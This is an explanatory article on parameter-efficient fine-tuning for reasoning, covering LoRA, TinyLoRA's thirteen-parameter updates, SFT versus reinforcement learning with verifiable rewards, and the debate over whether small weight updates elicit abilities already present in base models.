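# Small weight updates in reasoning fine-tuning and what they show about where the ability came from

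## Weight updates, adapters and the question they raise

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. The model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and an open model of ordinary size has billions of them. Developers fine-tune models for many purposes, including reasoning. A model fine-tuned for reasoning writes a long chain of thought, thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) in which it checks its work, backtracks and tries again before answering. Models score far higher on hard mathematics after this fine-tuning.

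Surprisingly small changes to a model can improve its reasoning. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with about 32 billion weights, on 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. The add-on had less than 0.03% as many trainable numbers as the model. It raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, from 23% to 50%. Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy to 60%, so the add-on achieved about 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

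Researchers disagree about whether a small weight update shows that the base model could already reason and needed only a slight change to show it. The base model here is the model before this fine-tuning, which already followed instructions. The answer depends on what an update is, what "small" means, and what it would take for an ability to be there already.

### What fine-tuning does to a weight matrix

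Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. At each step of its computation, the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, a vector x. A weight matrix W turns x into a new vector Wx. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, and the entry in row i and column j of W sets how much input j contributes to output i. If x and Wx each contain 4,096 numbers, W has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 16.8 million. A large model contains hundreds of such matrices.

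Training compares the model's output with a target, computes which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly that way. After many such steps, W has become W' = W + ΔW, where ΔW is the weight update. Since W'x = Wx + ΔWx, the fine-tuned matrix adds a correction to what the old one computes. Even a tiny update acts on vectors that billions of older weights helped compute, so a good score after fine-tuning is never due to the update alone.

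### Two routes to a reasoning model

Ward and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to predict a finished solution to a problem, token by token. The solution usually comes from a stronger model. The loss is the sum, over all tokens, of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The 1,000 solutions in this experiment contained roughly 10 million tokens, all of which contributed to the weight updates.

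The other route is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training models after pretraining, introduced the name. The model writes its own attempts at a problem instead of learning from supplied solutions, a program checks the final answers, and the correct attempts earn a reward. Training then makes the tokens of rewarded attempts more probable. In the version that *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes, every token of a correct response gets +1 and every token of an incorrect one gets −1, whether or not that token affected the outcome.

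SFT and RLVR differ in how much information they give the model and where the training text comes from. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that demonstrations don't mark which parts matter, so the model has to fit both the useful method and the incidental phrasing. In RLVR, the useful information is entirely in the reward, which carries at most one bit per attempt when an answer is simply right or wrong, and the irrelevant variation tends to cancel out over many fresh attempts. However, SFT can show a model text it would hardly ever have written, while plain RLVR can reinforce only what the model produces. Many RLVR methods also subtract the average reward for a group of attempts at the same problem from each attempt's reward, so if every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the problem contributes nothing to training.

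Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, warn against assuming that SFT always adds new abilities and RLVR always sharpens old ones. The key factor is where the candidate solutions come from. SFT can train a model on its own correct attempts, in which case nothing comes from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning can be combined with search or outside tools, which may bring in something from outside the model.

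### Four ways for an update to be small

People who write about small updates have at least four quantities in mind, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The number of trainable parameters is how many numbers training may adjust. Rank is the number of independent directions in the update matrix, ΔW. A rank-1 update is a column vector times a row vector, so the correction it adds always lies along the same line, and the input affects only its size and sign. The number of changed entries is how many weights have a different stored value after training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) converts this count into update sparsity, the share of weights that did not change, which equals 1 − (changed weights ÷ all weights). The norm measures how far the weights moved in total, usually with the Frobenius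 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW.

Two updates to a 4×4 matrix show how far these quantities can come apart:

```
        1  1  1  1              2  0  0  0
  P  =  1  1  1  1        Q  =  0  2  0  0
        1  1  1  1              0  0  2  0
        1  1  1  1              0  0  0  2
```

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 8 (one column and one row) | 4 (the diagonal only) |
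| Rank | 1 | 4, the maximum |
| Changed entries | 16 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Frobenius norm | 4 | 4 |

P and Q have the same norm. P changes every weight but has rank 1, the lowest a nonzero update can have, while Q changes only a quarter of the weights and has full rank. Multiplying either matrix by 0.001 shrinks its norm a thousandfold but doesn't change its rank or its number of nonzero entries.

Some real models show the same pattern as Q on a large scale. Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. In DeepSeekMath 7B, 68.5% of the weights had not changed, yet the update matrices had on average 99.4% of the highest possible rank. But *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the parameters changed in every fine-tuned variant of Qwen3-14B, including the one trained by reinforcement learning.

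Counting changed entries also requires a rule for what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. Their models store weights in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with about three significant decimal digits, which can round away a small change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a much stricter test, counting a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights in its matrix. By that test, reinforcement learning changed no weights, even in a full fine-tune.

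The two training routes differ most consistently in the norm of the weight change. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the relative weight change after reinforcement learning was about 0.0014 in both Qwen2.5 models tested, compared with 0.0035 and 0.0094 after SFT. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a gap of one to two orders of magnitude. *GRRR* (2026) finds a gap of similar size in models that went through SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards. A higher learning rate or a longer run will usually increase the norm too, so a comparison of finished models reflects both the training method and the rest of the recipe.

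### LoRA and the arithmetic of adapters

The add-on in the AIME experiment was a LoRA adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), proposed to freeze the original matrix W and train two thin matrices beside it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA then has the same shape as W, but its rank cannot exceed r, which the trainer chooses in advance. The constant α sets the scale of the correction. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA starts at zero and training begins from exactly the base model. After training, the trainer can add the correction to W and discard A and B, which leaves a model with the original size and speed.

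LoRA trains r × (d + k) numbers where full fine-tuning trains d × k. For one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix:

| Method | Trainable parameters | Share of full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |

Even a rank-1 adapter has millions of parameters when it is applied across a whole model. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports about 3 million for a rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter file is about 6 megabytes, compared with roughly 16 gigabytes for the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports 2.5 million parameters at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32.

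A LoRA adapter therefore has few trainable parameters and low rank. It still usually changes every entry of the weight matrix, because even at rank 1 the product BA, like P above, generally has a nonzero value in every position. The norm of the change has to be measured. *NormTune* (2026) finds that rank-256 adapters moved the weights much less than full fine-tuning did, especially in the early layers.

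Parameter count and rank can also vary separately. LoRA-XS, a variant of LoRA, takes its outer matrices from W, freezes them, and trains only an r × r matrix between them. At rank 1, this means training 196 numbers for all of Qwen2.5-7B. Morris and colleagues raised a model's score by training only 13 parameters. According to *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026), another method, MoRA, produces higher-rank updates than LoRA with a comparable number of parameters.

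Sometimes the weight update comes from another model. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines a task vector, τ, as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its pretrained weights. Any model θ of the same architecture can be updated without further training by adding the vector to its weights, θ + λτ, where λ sets the strength of the update. A task vector from full fine-tuning has as many entries as the model has weights, so it is small only if its norm is small or most of its entries are zero.

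Ilharco and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. A random vector of the same magnitude left the share at 4.8%, so the direction of a change can matter much more than its size.

### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation is training that makes a model use an ability its weights already supported. Suppose a model was trained on millions of pages of French but answers every English question in English. Training it on a few dozen English questions with French answers will make it answer such questions in French, using the French it had already learned.

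Teaching adds an ability or knowledge that the weights did not support before. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on the telephone directory of an office that opened after the model's training data ended. Rearranging what the model already knew could not have produced those numbers, so fine-tuning had to store them in the weights.

With training, the first model goes from giving 0% of its answers in French to nearly 100%, and the second goes from getting 0% of the telephone numbers right to nearly 100%. The scores change by the same amount for opposite reasons. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, and that accuracy can rise in either case. It proposes a measure in bits instead of accuracy.

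A very large gain in accuracy also does not prove that training added a new ability. Li and Liu analyse reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the base model. At the optimum, training multiplies the base model's odds between two answers by e raised to the power (difference in reward ÷ β). If the reward difference is 1 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A correct solution that was 1,000 times less likely than a common wrong one would then become about 22 times more likely. If these were the only two answers, accuracy would rise from 0.1% to about 96%, although the base model could already write both. Actual training may not reach that optimum, but the example shows how much reweighting alone can raise accuracy.

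Reasoning is harder to classify than French or telephone numbers. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so in a strict sense it "can" write every proof. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce within set limits on attempts, search and further training. If a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each step right 70% of the time, it will complete the whole solution in about 0.08% of its attempts. At 95% per step, it would succeed 36% of the time. Part of the disagreement over small updates is about where to set the limits. Someone who samples the base model 5,000 times will find correct solutions and say that fine-tuning elicited an existing ability, while someone who samples it 50 times will probably find none and may well say that fine-tuning created a new one.

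Some researchers think the pretrained model already had the ability, as *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) states outright, and they take the small size of the update as a sign that adaptation only brings it out. Others think the small size shows only that the training is efficient. They can cite experiments by Thinking Machines to argue that an adapter suffices whenever it has room for the information in the training data, wherever the ability came from. A third group argues that a small update can add something new, because even a rank-1 adapter has millions of numbers in which to store it and, as Li and Liu grant, good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

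## The case that a small update shows the ability was already there

The view that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already has is older than today's reasoning models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called it the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the later training that turns the model into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use when responding to people.

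Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment mostly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough. To test this, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer it to a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples.

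*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that LIMA and its follow-ups mostly evaluated chat, where the necessary changes are largely cosmetic. An assistant can win chat comparisons without reasoning any better. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to measure the superficial part of what an aligned model has learned by giving a base model only that part, then comparing the two models on mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness. This part accounted for much of what alignment had added, especially in safety and detoxification, but not all of it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes some of the dispute to loose terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", and restates the hypothesis in bits.

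### From a small update to an existing ability

Reasoning is a harder test for the hypothesis, because a change in tone alone doesn't help a model solve equations. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless take a similar view of reinforcement learning on mathematics, calling it "sparse policy selection, not capability acquisition". On this view, the right steps are already among the base model's candidates, and training makes it choose them more reliably.

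The argument from small updates to that conclusion has four steps:

1. Fine-tuning raises the model's reasoning score by a large amount.
2. The weight update is too small to hold the skill behind the higher score.
3. Everything the fine-tuned model can do comes from the base weights and the update together.
4. So the base weights already held the skill, and the update only brought it into use.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the update is too small to have created the ability, since the gain can be measured and the fine-tuned weights are by definition the old weights plus the update. Zhou and colleagues started from the hypothesis that the ability was already there and predicted that a little training would be enough. Inferring the hypothesis from the success of a little training works only if nothing else could explain that success, and the size premise is supposed to rule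 out the alternatives.

Akgül and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the size of the update. They compared four pairs of models, each a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning. At every token of the base model's solutions, they checked which token the trained model ranked first. The two models agreed at 96% to 99% of positions. Where they disagreed, the trained model's top token was nearly always among the base model's five most likely, and on average it was close to the base model's second most likely. The disagreements fell mostly where the base model's prediction of the next token was uncertain.

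The researchers then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' choices differed. The score matched the trained model's exactly. This was almost guaranteed, because without random sampling, the substitutions reproduce what the trained model would have written. The informative results are that changing 1% to 4% of the tokens was enough, and that random substitutions didn't help.

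Still, small changes to individual tokens can add up over a long solution. If training changes 20 tokens in a 1,000-token solution, and the base model gave each of them a probability of 20%, the base model would make all 20 choices about once in 100 trillion attempts. Its real chance of solving the problem is far better than that, because there are usually many routes to a right answer. But even if each token was a plausible candidate, the base model might never have written the whole solution.

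One result from full fine-tuning is also evidence against this view. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral-Small-24B up to 128 attempts per problem before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model solved 13 to 30 percentage points more of the problems at least once, depending on the number of attempts. They conclude that training did more than rerank answers the model already produced.

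The argument from size needs an update much smaller than an ordinary adapter. A rank-1 adapter takes up 6 megabytes, enough to store roughly a million words of plain text. Nobody knows how many bytes it takes to store the habit of checking one's work, but 6 million might well be plenty.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues provide the most striking example. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W as follows:

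W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition of W, which writes W as a sum of rank-1 pieces ordered by strength. TinyLoRA keeps only the r strongest, and r is 2 in the main experiments. V then holds the two input directions W responds to most strongly, U holds the matching output directions, and Σ holds their strengths. Each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ.

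The sum in the brackets is therefore also a 2 × 2 matrix, which sets how much of each input direction goes to each output direction. This gives the elicitation view some support beyond the parameter count, because the update to a matrix can only recombine directions that the matrix already used heavily.

LoRA-XS at rank 1 trains one parameter per weight matrix, or 196 for Qwen2.5-7B. To go lower, Morris and colleagues made several weight matrices share the same parameters. In the method *How Low Can You Go* describes, each weight matrix has its own random P matrices, so a shared parameter changes each weight matrix differently. If all the weight matrices share, the whole model can have a single trainable parameter. With 13 parameters, about 15 weight matrices share each one. At two bytes each, the 13 parameters fill 26 bytes, just enough to store the phrase "check each step of the sum".

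Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school word problems, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the RLVR methods that compare each attempt with its group's average. The model wrote four attempts at each problem, and only an exact match with the correct answer earned a reward. Three passes through the data came to about 90,000 attempts. For each update size, the researchers tried seven learning rates and kept the best, averaging over three runs. They also trained updates of the same sizes with SFT:

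| Trainable parameters | Accuracy after GRPO | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Even a single parameter added about 4 points under GRPO. Training 13 parameters with GRPO reached 91%, so good settings exist and SFT failed to find them. Morris and colleagues attribute this to SFT also having to fit the incidental detail in the demonstrations.

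An update this small can't have memorised the answers to 7,500 problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds on this by using TinyLoRA to compress the result of training enough to prove a meaningful limit on how much worse the model will do on new problems than on the ones it was trained on.

Morris and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer trainable parameters, in absolute numbers, to reach 95% of what full fine-tuning achieves. They suggest that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful for many tasks. This trend is hard to explain if the update has to contain the skill, but it makes sense if the skill is already in the base model, because larger models have usually learned more. However, larger models also tend to have more matrices, so each shared parameter changes more weights, which could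 explain part of the trend.

Morris and colleagues offer an explanation close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. One theory, they write, is that the model's parameters already hold the knowledge needed for the task and only the style has to change. In particular, making a model write longer answers may take few parameters, and longer answers can greatly improve results in mathematics.

### How much of the full gain a tiny update recovers

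A fairer measure than the raw score is the recovery share, which is the smaller update's gain over the base model divided by the gain from full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues ran a second experiment that makes it possible to calculate this. They trained on 8,523 harder problems and reported scores on six mathematics tests, from GSM8K to the AIME. The shares below follow from the average scores in their table:

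| Model (their label) | Trainable parameters | Average score | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | 392 | 54.4 | 95% |
| | all (7.6 billion) | 55.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 37.2 | 0% |
| | 196 | 43.7 | 29% |
| | 392 | 52.8 | 70% |
| | 100,352 | 55.0 | 80% |
| | all (7.6 billion) | 59.5 | 100% |

Full fine-tuning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the model specialised in mathematics, by 22.3 points, compared with 14.9 for the other model. Training 196 parameters recovered only 29% of the 22.3-point gain, and even 100,000 parameters recovered only four fifths of it. This would be expected if the update itself had to supply some of the improvement, but it isn't proof, since selecting among more of a model's existing behaviours could also take more parameters.

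The averages also hide large differences between tests. For the model labelled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, nearly two-thirds of the average gain from 13 parameters comes from two competition tests, the AIME and the AMC, which have 30 and 40 problems, so their scores are noisy. On Minerva Math, a test of more technical problems, 13 parameters recovered 11% of the gain from full fine-tuning and 196 recovered 88%. So even if 13 parameters are enough for word problems, they aren't enough for everything that full fine-tuning improved.

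### A problem with the baselines

Morris and colleagues list Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before fine-tuning at 76% on GSM8K in one experiment and at 88.2% in the other. From the higher baseline, training 13 parameters adds only 3.6 points. A February 2026 newsletter review, The Weekly Kaitchup's *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??*, describes a rise from around 88% to about 91% and calls the experiments "interesting but incomplete".

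An untrained model can score 12 points lower in one experiment than in another because the prompt is different or the checking program is stricter about answer format. A correct answer in the wrong format then counts as a mistake, and training that rewards exact matches will quickly fix this. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has the same discrepancy. Morris and colleagues report that a tiny update raised its GSM8K score by more than 10 points to 70%, so it must have started below 60%. Their table for the harder experiment lists the same untrained model at 76%.

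The recovery shares have a more serious problem. Morris and colleagues took the scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models from Zeng and colleagues. They list these scores under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but in Zeng and colleagues' paper the scores belong to the plain Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained. The Instruct model had already received much more training, including on mathematics. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives its scores without any extra training as 91.6% on GSM8K and 75.5% on MATH. Morris and colleagues report 91.8% on GSM8K and 74.6% on a 500-problem sample of MATH after training 13 parameters.

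If Morris and colleagues trained the plain model and mislabelled it, the shares of 66% and 87% are still valid. If they trained the Instruct model, as they say, Qwen's developers could be responsible for most of the apparent 66%. The rows for Qwen2.5-Math-7B match in both sources, so its 29% is more trustworthy.

If the Instruct model could already score 91.6% with a suitable prompt, the ability must have been there before the update, as the elicitation view holds. But then the update didn't produce a large gain in reasoning, and the experiment shows only that 13 numbers can have the same effect as a better prompt. Morris and colleagues don't discuss the two baselines, though their theory that only the style has to change is compatible with this reading.

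### Qwen, Llama and memory

Morris and colleagues also tested Llama models, which improved much less with tiny updates. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. The newer Qwen3-8B scored close to 82% with one trained parameter, around 5 points above its baseline, and 94.7% with 13. The gap also appeared in models of about 3 billion parameters, where training 100 parameters brought Qwen to 74% and Llama to 60%.

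Critics take this as a sign that the finding is mainly about Qwen. Morris and colleagues had already suggested that differences in architecture or pretraining may be responsible, and that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. According to The Weekly Kaitchup, nobody has explained why Qwen learns mathematics so easily from reinforcement learning, but the main point seems to hold for Llama too, since it also learns with an update of only a few bytes.

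The elicitation view predicts this gap, because a model with more of the ability already in its weights should need a smaller update. The 2026 conference paper *Mirage or Method?* examines several surprising claims about reinforcement learning, such as that one training example can be as effective as a whole dataset. It identifies the pretrained model's existing strength at the task as a key factor in whether such claims hold. Zeng and colleagues found a related difference in how models write. Qwen2.5-7B already checked its work and backtracked before reinforcement learning, and this changed little with training. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of responses with these behaviours rose from almost none to about half.

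However, if Qwen saw problems like the test problems during pretraining, a tiny update may partly be bringing out remembered answers. Those answers would also have been in the weights before the update, and recalling them would raise the score in the same way, even though recall isn't an ability to reason.

### Searching without gradients

*How Low Can You Go* reports an independent rerun of TinyLoRA on ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with between 1 and 256 trainable parameters. The models include the plain Qwen2.5-7B, correctly labelled, which avoids the confusion over baselines. The rerun supports the claim that tiny updates retain most of the gain from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models, although it measures that gain against large-scale LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

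The researchers also replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimisation, a much simpler kind of search. The program picks values for the few trainable numbers, has the model attempt a batch of problems, and counts the correct answers. It then uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next values. It never calculates how to adjust individual weights, and it searches only the region around the base model that GRPO could have reached.

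With four parameters or fewer, the search did as well as GRPO or better. When the researchers scored the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on their single most likely answer, the search passed GRPO's final result after about 2,000 attempts on average, compared with the roughly 101,000 that GRPO used. Good settings must therefore be easy to find close to the base model, as one would expect if the update only has to select an existing ability. The search was clearly ahead on two of the Qwen models and roughly level with GRPO on the others. A tie doesn't show that either method helped much, so the evidence is strongest for Qwen, the family already known to respond well.

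Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mathematics and that their findings may not apply to science or creative writing. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to robotics, training between a handful and a few hundred parameters to change how high a robot holds an object while carrying it. The robot's control model had already learned 130 tasks, and carrying height is part of how it performs tasks it can already do. An experiment like this can test whether tiny updates steer behaviour outside mathematics, but not whether they could teach the robot a new task.

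## The case that a small update shows only efficient training

A small update may reflect how little information the training supplied and how the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) turned that information into changes. Neither has much to do with where the ability came from.

The main source for this view is *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines published in September 2025. They tested when a LoRA adapter learns as well as full fine-tuning, using ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and trying a range of learning rates for every condition. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so a comparison at a single rate would have been unfair to one of the methods.

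For SFT, the researchers trained for one pass through the Tulu 3 dataset, which teaches models to follow instructions, and part of OpenThoughts3, a set of reasoning traces. They measured loss instead of test scores. High-rank adapters learned about as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first but then learned more slowly, and the slowdown generally came sooner at lower ranks. The researchers think these adapters ran out of capacity to store what was in the data.

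LoRA's performance depended on more than the size of the adapters. Adapters on the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, did worse than adapters of about the same size on the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help.

The researchers first ran reinforcement learning on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, using GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. They avoided Qwen at first because its pretraining data had already improved its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. At the best learning rate, a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and mostly harder dataset, with up to 8,192 tokens per attempt. Progress was almost identical at every rank, and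 results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME were similar. Both adapters and full fine-tuning taught the model to backtrack and check its work.

### Counting the bits

Schulman and his colleagues expected this result from an estimate of how much information each kind of training can supply. Language models typically have a loss of about 1 bit per token, so supervised fine-tuning on 10 million tokens can supply up to about 10 million bits. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is.

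The MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each:

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

That is about a tenth of the 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would give the adapter room for 6 million bits. The 2-bit figure comes from whole models, but *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the capacity of adapters directly.

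The same count applies to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning without SFT first. Its training had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That makes about 5.3 million attempts, or 5.3 million bits at one bit per attempt. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

The bit count depends only on the number of attempts. Suppose two models go through the MATH training. One already knows the mathematics and learns to use it, while the other works out new methods by trial and error. Each receives at most 320,000 bits, so either update should fit in a rank-1 adapter, and we can't tell from the adapter's success which kind of learning happened.

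The same is true of SFT, as the office telephone directory from earlier shows. If 1,000 people have random four-digit extensions, each extension takes about 13 bits and the whole list about 13,000. Training a model on the list clearly teaches it something new, yet the information would fit easily in a rank-1 adapter. A huge dataset of familiar facts in an unfamiliar style could exceed the same adapter's capacity while teaching the model hardly anything new.

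The bit count explains ordinary adapters better than it explains TinyLoRA, whose 13 parameters hold only 208 bits, far fewer than the rewards could have supplied.

### How the training method shapes the update

The training recipe affects the size of an update. It also affects the shape, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*. They trained rank-16 adapters on eight Llama and Qwen models and tracked the effective rank of the updates. The effective rank is 1 if the whole update lies in one direction and 16 if it spreads evenly over 16 directions.

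The researchers moved from SFT to GRPO one ingredient at a time. Two of the intermediate methods used the same attempts, which the model had written in advance. One trained only on the correct attempts, while the other subtracted the group's average reward, so that training made the tokens in incorrect attempts less likely. Effective rank fell at every learning rate with the subtraction, but without it rose at intermediate learning rates after about the first 25 steps. Both methods started from the same models with the same abilities, so the difference in effective rank can only have come from the training rule.

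A higher rank doesn't always help either. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that under GRPO, LoRA performed about equally well across low ranks, then collapsed abruptly at high ones. Larger batches and larger groups of attempts didn't fix the collapse. Rank therefore affects training stability as well as how much an adapter can store.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, repeated part of the Thinking Machines study with SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model. Over 500 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, the average reward with a rank-1 adapter matched that with full fine-tuning. These rewards were for the training problems, so they are weaker evidence than a test on new ones. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that LoRA also matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning from human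 feedback on LLaMA-7B.

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports conflicting results. Full fine-tuning reached an overall accuracy of 44.9%, standard LoRA 42.5% and a rank-1 adapter 40.5%. The paper concludes that RLVR needs a minimum amount of flexibility in the update. However, its rank-1 adapter was much smaller relative to the model than the one in the Llama experiment, with 0.0015% as many parameters as the model compared with about 0.04%. That could explain the poor result at rank 1, but not why standard LoRA also scored below full fine-tuning.

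*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, tests the bit count more directly. If information determines the rank an adapter needs, richer rewards should require higher ranks. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with one reward per attempt, one per reasoning step or one per token. The per-token rewards came from a stronger model's predictions.

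Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning under all three reward schemes. It scored 55.0% against 55.3% with one reward per attempt, and 42.7% against 42.0% with one per token. Rewarding each step worked at first, but accuracy then collapsed at every rank because the model kept adding steps and never gave an answer. Gernitis concludes that adapters are limited by the optimiser's behaviour rather than by the amount of information. But each run had only 1,600 attempts, so even the most informative reward may not have supplied enough information to exceed a rank-1 adapter's capacity.

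Gernitis nevertheless thinks the base model already had the skill. Before training, the model solved 53.5% of problems at least once in four attempts. After training with one reward per attempt, it solved about 52% in a single attempt. Unlike the adapter's rank, this comparison is evidence about where the ability came from, though it is rough because the two tests used different settings.

### Intrinsic dimension, an older version of the idea

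Researchers were asking how few numbers training needs to adjust well before LoRA existed. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wrote a network's weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of D starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Training adjusts only z, so the weights can move in only d randomly chosen directions. The researchers increased d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and they called that value the intrinsic dimension of the task.

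| Task | Weights in the network | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 562 | 4 |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 199,210 | 750 |
| Playing the video game Pong | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Memorising random labels for 50,000 digits | 959,610 | 190,000 |

These networks started with random weights, so they couldn't already play Pong or recognise digits, but adjusting a few thousand numbers was enough to teach them. Memorising random labels took about 250 times as many numbers as recognising digits, because random labels follow no rule and the network had to store each one separately. The count reflects how much a network has to store, and a useful skill may need very little.

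Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pretrained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They trained RoBERTa-Large to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing by adjusting about 200 numbers, and it reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. That standard is lenient for a yes-or-no task, because guessing gets about half the answers right. They also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa model and found that, as pretraining went on, they could reach the 90% standard by adjusting steadily fewer numbers.

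Larger pretrained models also tended to need fewer numbers. In the digit-recognition networks that Li and colleagues trained from scratch, a 24-fold difference in size changed the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33. So the advantage of larger language models probably comes from what they learned in pretraining, not just from their size.

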